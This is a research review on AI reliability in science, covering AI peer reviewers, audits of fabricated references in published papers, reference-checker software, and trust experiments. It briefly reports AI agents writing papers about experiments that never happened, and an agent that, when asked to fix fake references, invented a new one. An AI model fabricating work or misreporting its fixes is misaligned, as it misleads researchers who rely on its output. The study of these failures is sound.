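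In another 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI had described something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described that correction and gave an equation for it. These errors, along with the omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test, suggest that AI reviewers are particularly unreliable about what a paper leaves out. An author can catch these false claims by searching the manuscript. Finding real omissions takes more work, and a checklist of what papers in the field should report would probably help more than another AI review.

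The AI reviewers did especially well at tedious work. The scientists praised them 45 times for checking statistics and methods and 28 times for reading the submitted code. In one case, GPT-5.2 found that a paper's equation didn't match its algorithm, which no other reviewer had noticed. The scientist assessing the paper said they rarely read code when reviewing because it takes so long.

An AI reviewer can make useful criticisms and still reach a poor decision about whether to publish. Liu and colleagues describe a study called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some raised concerns about research integrity but still scored the paper high enough to accept it. An editor who uses AI reviews should therefore read the comments and give little weight to the score.

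### What has changed with newer models

The 45 scientists assessed models from late 2025, and Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 from earlier that year. Litvak ran his tests between March and June 2026. None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so today's best models may find more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

Kim and colleagues also tested some later models, using an AI instead of the scientists to judge the criticisms. With a limit of five criticisms per paper, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, up from 89% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.4 made only 27% of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made, down from 32% for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.7 made 39% of them, about the same as Opus 4.5, and the share of its own criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported fell from 75% to 71%.

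These shares were low partly because the number of criticisms was limited. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 up to 15 per paper, it made 42% of the humans' good criticisms, with no loss of precision. A researcher who asks even a good model for "the main problems" with a draft may therefore get an accurate but very incomplete list.

Newer models did not always do better in Litvak's test either. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors, compared with 59 for Opus 4.6, and made fewer comments overall. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that an upgrade has improved a tool for a particular task. Researchers can check a new model with Litvak's method by planting ten errors, including a few deletions, in a paper they know well and counting how many the model finds. Reviewing one paper cost less than 50 cents with most of the models he tested.

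## Audits of false references in published papers

When a published paper cites a work that doesn't exist, its authors accepted the reference without finding the work. Fabricated references are direct evidence of unchecked reliance, and unlike survey answers, they don't depend on anyone's honesty or memory. They are also easy to count because software can look up millions of titles in databases of published work, whereas judging whether a source supports a claim takes a reader who knows the subject.

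In 2026, several teams released counts of false references in published papers. They agree that false references are rare but have become much more common since 2023. The two largest audits differ by a factor of about 20 on how many there are.

### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published their audit as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team took almost 2.5 million biomedical papers, dating from January 2023 to February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. About 97 million references in these papers had an identifier, a code that should lead to the database record of the cited work. Software compared each reference with its record and, if they didn't match, searched for the cited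 title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of the four, and otherwise as a real work with the wrong identifier.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, so the share of affected papers grew about tenfold. Fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose faster, from about 4 to 56.9, because the average number in each affected paper also rose, from about 1.1 to 1.6.

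The software's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references were probably real. That hardly affects the trend. A more serious limitation is that the team didn't estimate recall, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out. Recall was probably low, because the software never looked up references without an identifier. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the software could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. Perhaps a chatbot made up a code that was already in use, or a publisher's system attached the closest match.

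### An estimate for four collections

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the references' titles instead, so they didn't need identifiers. They examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most came from three collections of preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The rest came from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

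The researchers found 95.1% of the references in two large databases. Many of the others were websites, reports or titles that software had copied incorrectly from the paper. After an AI model removed the non-academic items and repaired titles, 1.54% of references remained unmatched, and a Google Scholar search reduced the number further.

Some of the unmatched references were real, so Zhao and colleagues didn't count them all as fabricated. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they attributed only the increase since then to AI. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references went unmatched in 2021 and 14 did in 2025, they would estimate that four of the 14 were hallucinated, but they couldn't identify which ones.

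| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Last authors' earlier papers, compared with similar papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62.1% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 62.6% fewer |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 73.2% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27.4% fewer |

An estimated 146,932 references across the four collections were hallucinated in 2025. The data stop in August, so this total assumes that the trends continued until December. The SSRN rate of 1.91% is less certain than the others because it is based on only about 40,000 references (767 of them hallucinated), compared with about 860,000 for arXiv that month.

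These estimates would be too high if anything else made real references harder to match after 2022. For instance, very recent works may not have reached the databases yet. But AI is probably the main cause, because the excess was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers followed the same pattern.

Both audits show the sharpest rise in false references starting in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the 100 to 200 days a journal takes to publish a paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprints appear almost at once and their rates rose at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tools that search the web and compile citations became common around then. Such tools could explain the rise even though searching greatly reduces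 fabrication, because a tool that invents 5% of its references will add more false ones to the literature than a tool that invents 30% if people take ten times as many references from it.

### Why the two audits differ

In PubMed Central, which both teams studied, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the number of fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

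A fairer comparison uses rates per reference from nearly the same period. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The average paper in their audit had about 39 references with identifiers, so about one in 7,700 of the references they verified was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is about one in 370, roughly 20 times as high.

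Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with identifiers and counted those they could not find. Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess across a whole population, which includes fabrications that nobody could confirm individually and perhaps some real works. A journal editor who wants to correct particular papers needs a list like the one Topaz and colleagues made. Zhao and colleagues' figure is probably closer to the true extent of the problem, because Topaz and colleagues skipped references without identifiers, which are the most likely to be invented.

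Both teams also relied on titles, so they would generally miss a reference that combines a real title with invented authors. People who checked references by hand in smaller audits often found this error.

### Which papers and authors

Most affected papers contain only a few false references. In the Lancet audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.4 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the collection. The share with at least half unmatched rose by less than 0.2 points in three collections and by 2 points in SSRN.

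Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't due to a few bad papers, but SSRN may be an exception. If 2% of SSRN papers have reference lists of average length that are at least half false, those papers alone make at least 1% of all SSRN references false, which is more than half of SSRN's excess.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz thinks a correction may be enough when a paper has only one or two such references and its findings don't depend on them. He believes many of these cases are honest mistakes by authors who didn't verify what an AI tool gave them.

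Zhao and colleagues found much higher rates of false references in social science and computer science than in other fields. The result for computer science is more convincing, because the researchers could compare it with mathematics and physics within arXiv. They used SSRN preprints for social science and PubMed Central articles for medicine, so part of the difference between those two fields may come from peer review or from how each collection records references.

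Papers with hallucinated references tended to come from researchers who had published less. Zhao and colleagues counted the last author's papers up to 2022 and compared the total with that for similar papers from the same field and time. The gap was at least 60% in the preprint collections but only 27% in PubMed Central. Small teams and authors working alone also had higher rates of hallucinated references. Newcomers may recognise fewer false references, use AI more, or have fewer co-authors who might notice a mistake, but the audit can't separate these explanations.

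By 2025, these less experienced authors were publishing about as much as the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may be helping careless researchers produce more papers. That may be true, but people who were new to research in 2022 would usually publish more by 2025 even without AI.

Zhao and colleagues also found that hallucinated references tend to name prominent people, so recognising the author is an even weaker check. When the names matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the people credited in comparable real references.

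Reviewers and editors remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This sample leaves out preprints that journals rejected, perhaps sometimes because of their references. But some of the references that disappeared may have been removed for unrelated reasons, such as an author cutting a paragraph. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically check references, but the papers they rejected had a hallucination rate 4.5 times that of the papers they accepted. Even so, they let through an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references.

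### Conference papers checked by hand

In smaller audits, people can examine every suspicious reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, studied 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences on language technology. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with references it couldn't match. The researchers then searched for those references themselves and confirmed at least one false reference in 295 papers, or 10% of those flagged. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP in late 2025, the share was 3.7%.

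These percentages are probably too low, because Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences. They are still far higher than the Lancet team's figure of one paper in 458 for 2025. One reason may be that language technology researchers use AI more than biomedical researchers do. Another may be that people checking by hand can also catch references that have no identifier.

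In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 113,588 references in papers on teaching computing published since 2021. They flagged 464 as suspicious and confirmed that 30 of these were hallucinated. The 30 appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, hallucinated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

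Of the 30 references, 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. One credited a paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers, none of whom wrote it. An author who searched only for the title would have found a real paper and might have stopped checking.

Not all false references come from AI. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid reference, meaning one that the team couldn't trace or whose details were seriously wrong. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61%. If ordinary mistakes continued at the old rate, they would account for about 55% of the affected papers in 2025. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it.

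Authors can also copy a reference to a nonexistent paper from a database. Sakai and colleagues found an invented ACL paper listed in Google Scholar, so an author could have cited it without using AI. They therefore argue that a single false reference doesn't prove AI use and shouldn't lead to an automatic penalty. A false reference does suggest that the author never opened the cited paper.

Two audits of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, used different methods and produced quite different results. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one paper in 20. It also counted real works cited with largely wrong author lists, which explains part of the gap.

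Earlier searches missed some false references. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, rechecked 50 NeurIPS papers in which a company, GPTZero, had found 100 false references, and confirmed 36 more. They also found that 26 of the original 100 were already gone from the published versions, so an audit's results can depend on when it takes place.

Conferences have begun to act on such findings. In its *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, ACL (2026) announced that the organisers of its 2026 conference had rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted. Software flagged suspicious references during final checks, and experts confirmed that the cited works did not exist. Sakai and colleagues argue against such penalties in their audit, which appeared in the proceedings of the same conference.

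### One paper from draft to correction

A paper about Hong Kong's falling fertility was published with false references. A doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong wrote it with Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean. Yip said that the student had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them (Ngo, 2025, *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*). Yip learned of the problem only after publication.

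The paper appeared in *China Population and Development Studies* on 17 October 2025, and a social media user then questioned its references. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) reports that at least 20 of the 61 references appeared not to exist. The co-author, reviewers and editors had therefore all missed problems in about a third of the list.

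The publisher, Springer Nature, issued a correction on 10 November. According to the correction, the references contained "mismatches and inaccuracies" that did not affect the paper's conclusions, as The Standard's *Non-existent AI-generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* reports. Four days later, the journal announced in an editor's note that it was investigating. The university confirmed on 17 December that AI had generated non-existent references. Yip resigned as associate dean and applied to retract the paper, according to The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI-generated fake references*.

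The correction came only 24 days after publication, prompted by a reader who had looked up the references. Such corrections are unusual. In the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

Correcting a reference list may also leave unsupported claims in the text. Retraction Watch (2026) followed a medical article in which a hospital librarian had found many fake references. The final replacement list contained 25 sources that appeared to be real, but the text and all its claims stayed the same. If the original claims rested on works that didn't exist, finding real works to cite afterwards doesn't show that the claims are right. The author would have to read the new sources and be willing to change the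 text.

### Automated reference checkers

Free software can now check a reference list in minutes. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of these programs on 104 references that they had verified by hand, including 33 with problems such as false titles, wrong authors or dead links.

| Checker | Problem references caught, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
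|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The most sensitive checkers flagged about half of the real references as false. HalRef raised the most false alarms, possibly because its developer designed it for papers in ACL's format. The references came from only three documents, so small differences between the checkers mean little.

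Stringhini and Blackburn, who developed Hallucinator, got much better results in their test on the NeurIPS papers. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and 107 of these were false. It wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the real references, compared with 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. Stringhini and Blackburn had refined Hallucinator on computer science papers, which mostly cite works in well-organised databases. It would probably do worse on a historian's list of old books and archive documents. Many of the false alarms that remained after this refinement came from misreading a PDF, for example by treating an author's name as part of the title.

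Even a mediocre checker can save time. In the earlier example of a list of 40 references, where 2% are false on average and a missed error wastes an hour, spending two minutes on every reference wasn't worthwhile. At the error rates in Badalova and Mayr's test, Hallucinator would flag about 16 entries, each with about a 4% chance of being false. At the lower false alarm rate for NeurIPS papers, it would flag about two, each with roughly a 40% chance. Both figures are above the break-even point of 3.3%, so the flagged entries are worth checking by hand.

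General chat models are less suitable for detecting false references. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of genuine citations as hallucinated. Asking a model to correct its own references is not reliable either. Stringhini and Blackburn had two coding agents each write a survey paper and then fix any non-existent references. Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its false references from three to one. Codex 5.3 still had six after the correction, because it fixed one and invented another. Newer models may do better.

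The software costs publishers very little: Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. Checking the flagged references by hand takes much more work. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to examine 2,530 flagged references, of which 739 were invalid. Journals could avoid most of this work by sending flagged references back to the authors, who should have the cited papers at hand.

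Checkers will become less useful if false references spread into the databases they search. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that papers cite but that match no real publication. Their own method counted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so it would miss a fabricated reference that had spread this way.

### What the audits leave out

A published paper contains only the false references that its authors failed to catch. Suppose 0.4% of the references in a field are fabricated, and that chatbots used there invent 10% of the references they supply. Authors are catching none of the false references if they take 4% of their references from chatbots, but four-fifths if they take 20%. The audits can't show which is the case, because nobody knows how many references came from chatbots.

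For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't use a rate such as 0.27% to decide whether to check a chatbot's references. That rate covers all references, including the many that authors found for themselves. The rate among references a chatbot supplies could be many times higher.

Most respondents in Oxford University Press's survey said they have established ways of checking AI-generated citations, and the low rates are also compatible with that claim. Even at EMNLP 2025, more than 96% of papers had no confirmed false reference.

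The audits also don't show whether authors who missed a false reference trusted the tool, since people sometimes rely on tools they doubt. A co-author may also have assumed that someone else had checked. Many researchers don't check references, whatever the source. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% admitted to copying ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among those who used AI, 17.3% cited papers it had suggested without reading them.

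Retraction notices don't settle how researchers judge when to trust AI tools either. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a high-school student's paper because several references did not exist. According to the notice, the student had used AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified them. The notice doesn't record how reliable he thought the AI was.

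The largest gap is in detecting real papers cited for claims they don't support. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are a bigger problem than invented ones and that nobody can yet detect them well. Authors who didn't look up the false references in their papers may not have read the real ones either. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with hallucinated references, the real references also favoured prominent authors, which suggests that AI had chosen some of those too.

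As more tools search before they answer, the number of fabricated references could fall even if authors check no more than they do now. Authors would be citing real papers they hadn't read, but an audit that only tests whether references exist would show an improvement.

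## Experiments on whether trust follows reliability

In an experiment, investigators can set how often an AI is right and then see how often people follow it. The most direct experiments suggest that people's reliance on an AI follows its reliability only if they find out soon after each answer whether it was right. Most participants in these experiments were students. Other studies involved researchers and research tools, but they measured trust and not the tools' accuracy.

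### Following a good adviser and a bad one

Jones and colleagues published four experiments in November 2026. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The students then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which the instructions described only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

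The investigators told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, GPT-4.5 always disagreed with the student's original answer, and the investigators recorded whether the student switched. If reliance follows reliability, students who had seen GPT-4.5 be right four times should have switched more often than students who had seen it be wrong four times.

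The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Saw correct answers? | AI always right before | AI right half the time before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
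| 4 | 140 US adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Experiment 2 repeated Experiment 1 without showing students the correct answers. Students followed an adviser that had just given four wrong answers about as often as one that had just given four right ones. Experiment 3, in which students were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not, confirmed this result. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that students preferred the bad adviser.

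The percentages in Experiment 3 are lower because students were harder to persuade on the fifth question. In Experiments 1 and 2, that question was one the student had felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and GPT-4.5 always argued for the wrong answer.

The 67% in Experiment 3 is the share of students who, after seeing their adviser get four questions right, gave up a correct answer on its advice. Only 38% did so when they hadn't seen the correct answers. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but the students, like Anna in the earlier example, had learned only how good it was on average and couldn't recognise the one case in which it was wrong.

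People were somewhat able to tell when the AI was right on questions they felt sure about. Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments and estimated how often the AI would persuade people at different levels of confidence. When people were 50% confident, the AI was almost equally persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. At 90% confidence, it persuaded about 77% of those who had started with a wrong answer and 60% of those who had started with a right one.

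A gap of 17 percentage points is still small. Confidence is also an imperfect substitute for knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting the AI's arguments. But only 3% rated their expertise as advanced, so this finding may not apply to an epidemiologist discussing epidemiology.

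### High trust from the start

Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in the AI started high and fell when they saw errors. They had expected people to distrust the AI at first and follow it more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 4, adults recruited online talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant. When the adviser first disagreed with them, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the other person's. After four correct answers, 90% switched to the AI's answer, which was not a statistically significant increase.

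The students' ratings often reflected the AI's record better than their behaviour did. In Experiment 1, students followed the adviser that was always wrong 61% of the time, but then rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Some of this switching is understandable, because students were so unsure of their own answers that Jones and colleagues would have expected about 40% to switch by chance. In Experiment 2, students also noticed that the adviser that was always right made fewer errors than the others, but this made no difference to how often they followed it.

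The low trust ratings in the publishers' surveys therefore don't mean that researchers rarely rely on AI.

### Feedback in research

Jones and colleagues give several reasons to expect little feedback outside the laboratory. People mostly ask AI about things they don't know, so they are poorly equipped to notice errors. The consequences of bad advice may appear much later or have several possible causes, and some questions never get a definite answer.

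All of these problems are common in research. A doctoral student who relies on an AI summary of an unfamiliar field may not learn that it was wrong until a reviewer objects a year later. If a funder rejects a grant application, the applicant won't know whether the AI's literature review was to blame. A historian may never find out whether an AI's explanation of a failed treaty was right.

Other research tasks provide feedback almost immediately, such as when a script crashes, a search for a reference finds nothing, or Lean rejects a proof. Researchers can also check an AI tool's answers themselves, whereas participants in these experiments were not allowed to look anything up. The condition without feedback is therefore a good model of researchers who accept a summary without checking it, but not of those who open the cited papers.

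Even researchers who check a tool's output may misjudge its reliability if they check only what looks suspicious. Suppose a tool writes 100 summaries and 20 are wrong. If a researcher notices five of the errors and assumes the other 95 summaries are fine, she will think the tool is right 95% of the time instead of 80%.

Telling a perfect adviser from a hopeless one is also much easier than comparing two decent tools. A tool that is right 95% of the time has an 81% chance of answering four questions in a row correctly, and one that is right 85% of the time has a 52% chance, so four answers do little to distinguish them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need to check about 140 answers from each tool. Few people will do this by hand, so published tests remain useful even to experienced users.

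The experiments may exaggerate how easily AI misleads people. The investigators instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible, even when it was wrong, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. A researcher whose name will be on the paper has more reason to resist being misled.

### Trust in a literature-review tool

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied trust in CoSLR, their system for academic literature reviews. CoSLR uses AI to draft research questions and search terms, extract information from papers and write the review. It stops at three points, where the user has to approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include and validate the final report.

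The study had 63 participants, mostly from software engineering, and 40 of them identified as researchers. Participants watched a short video, used CoSLR for about 15 minutes and filled in a questionnaire. In one question, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two answered 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

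Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of participants would accept AI summaries without checking them, but the question was about trust, not what people would do. Jones and colleagues found that the two can differ a lot.

High ratings were less common among researchers (12 of 40) than among other participants (10 of 23). But with so few people, the true rate among researchers could be anywhere from about 38 percentage points lower to 11 points higher, so the study doesn't show whether research experience makes people more cautious.

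People who expected CoSLR to save more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more (correlation 0.30). Islam and colleagues suspect that both answers partly reflect a general attitude to AI. Nobody completed a full review, so nobody could know how much time the tool would save. The lowest answer on the questionnaire was a saving of less than 25%, with no option for saving no time or losing some.

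These results can't show whether the 22 participants overtrusted CoSLR, because nobody measured how accurate its summaries were. If almost all the summaries were correct, a rating of 4 might be reasonable, and the people who answered 1 might have trusted it too little. Still, probably few participants had good grounds for a firm opinion after 15 minutes, so their high ratings may be another case of trust that starts high.

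### Trust that researchers described as calibrated

*Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI4OSN, a system that helps researchers collect and label social media posts. The 18 participants were researchers only in a broad sense, since half had used social media data in academic research but the other half had never done this kind of research.

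Each participant chose a topic, collected posts from X and labelled at least 25 of them as relevant or irrelevant. They then wrote instructions for an AI model, usually GPT-3.5, and compared its labels with their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their own label about 16% of the time. Later they read an AI summary of the posts and discussed their trust in the AI's output.

Six participants expressed high trust and seven expressed moderate trust, typically saying they would use the output as a reference but verify it first. Most of the others had little or no trust. Wang and colleagues write that participants "tended to calibrate their trust". They also state that they did not measure accuracy against an independent standard, so the interviews show that trust varied and many participants were cautious, but not whether their trust matched the output's accuracy.

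The study does contain one rough measure of the AI's performance. After participants made their changes, their labels still differed from the AI's on 52% of posts. There were only two possible labels, so an AI that labelled posts by tossing a coin would have disagreed with them on about 50%.

In the published results for each participant, the six who reported high trust disagreed with the AI on an average of 62% of posts, compared with 47% for the other twelve. One of the six said that the AI's labels closely matched their own, but the two differed on 21 of 26 posts. Another was comfortable letting the AI do the labelling instead of doing it manually, although it had disagreed with them on 25 of 27 posts.

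This comparison doesn't support the idea that trust followed performance, but it doesn't prove that the six overtrusted the AI either. With so few people, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and some participants may have been thinking more of the summaries, which they liked, than of the labels. Some instructions also didn't match what the participant was looking for. One person searched for posts about mental health but asked the AI to mark those containing "funds".

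Participants new to social media research also became more confident in their own work. Their average confidence in labelling posts rose from 2.0 to 4.1 out of 5 during a session of about 45 minutes, while confidence barely changed among experienced participants. The study did not test whether participants' work had improved.

### Trust in research abstracts

Knowing who wrote a text can also affect how much people trust it. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning read research abstracts. About 30% worked in academia and 59% in industry, and most had a doctorate or were working towards one. The researchers chose 150 machine learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and used three versions of each abstract: the original, the original edited by a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B), and one written entirely by that model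 from the text of the paper.

About half of the readers had to guess which version they were reading. They were right 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected by chance. They recognised only three of the 33 abstracts that AI had written entirely. The other readers knew how each abstract had been produced. Everyone rated statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy", and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from −2 to 2.

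| Abstract | Trust score, origin hidden | Trust score, origin known |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosure increases trust, even in abstracts written entirely by AI. The table gives some support to this for the other two versions, but the score for the AI-written abstracts hardly moved. Their claim about those abstracts depends on the fact that 0.54 differed significantly from a neutral score of zero while 0.51 did not, and such a small difference between the two scores is not evidence of a change.

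The study also can't show which readers had the right level of trust, because nobody checked the abstracts against the papers for accuracy. The readers couldn't check either, since they saw only the title and the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often broaden a paper's conclusions when they summarise it, and a reader can't notice this from the abstract alone.

### Longer explanations

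A longer answer can also raise people's confidence even when it is no more likely to be correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 adults in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were correct, after reading each question and the model's explanation of its answer. The participants, recruited through an online platform, were not researchers, and most knew little about the subjects of the harder questions.

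The investigators measured resolution as how often a person would give more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations succeeded about 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which people didn't see, would have succeeded 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

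In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

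Jones and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the conversation with a one-line hint stating the AI's answer. In the last round of Experiment 3, when the AI was always wrong, 17% of students switched after a hint and 42% after a conversation. Although students had more chances to find a flaw in the argument during a conversation, the AI also had more chances to persuade them.

These results are a warning to researchers because many AI research tools produce long reports. An expert may find more to test in a detailed explanation, such as an equation or the name of a dataset, than a member of the public would, but the detail helps only if the reader tests it.

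### How fast developers thought they were

People can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this in early 2025 with 16 software developers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers, who were not academics, worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task.

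Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Afterwards, they still estimated that AI had made them faster.

The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, shows that "19% slower" and "24% more hours" are both fair summaries. Its plausible values range from a 0.2% time saving to a 41.6% slowdown. Even a 0.2% saving is far below the 24% that developers predicted. METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating the speed-up more robust than the finding that AI slowed them down.

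A follow-up study suggests that AI no longer slows developers down. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, starting in August 2025. AI seemed to reduce working time by 18% for the ten who had taken part in the first study and by 4% for the 47 new developers. Both results were compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they understate the benefit because 30% to 50% of developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks removes the largest savings from the data.

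The first study is still useful evidence about judgement. Developers who finish a task with AI never see how long it would have taken without AI, so they get no feedback on their estimate of the time saved. The same is true of researchers. The scientists in OpenAI's survey who thought AI made them almost twice as fast may be right, but even experienced people doing familiar work can be far off in such estimates.

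### Ways to improve calibration

A method that makes people follow fewer wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones, so it can fail to improve their judgement. Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. After a warning about AI errors, she rejects ten of the 20 wrong answers, which halves her overreliance, but she also rejects 20 of the 80 right ones, so her score falls to 70. Researchers who counted only the wrong answers she accepted would conclude that the warning had helped.

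Feedback is the best-supported method for teaching people how reliable an AI is overall. In Experiments 1 and 2, students who saw the correct answers followed the bad adviser much less often than students who didn't (61% against 89%), and followed the good one about as often (95% against 90%). Feedback therefore reduced overtrust without causing undertrust. But it didn't help people judge individual answers. In Experiment 1, students answered 51% of the final questions correctly before the last conversation and 47% afterwards.

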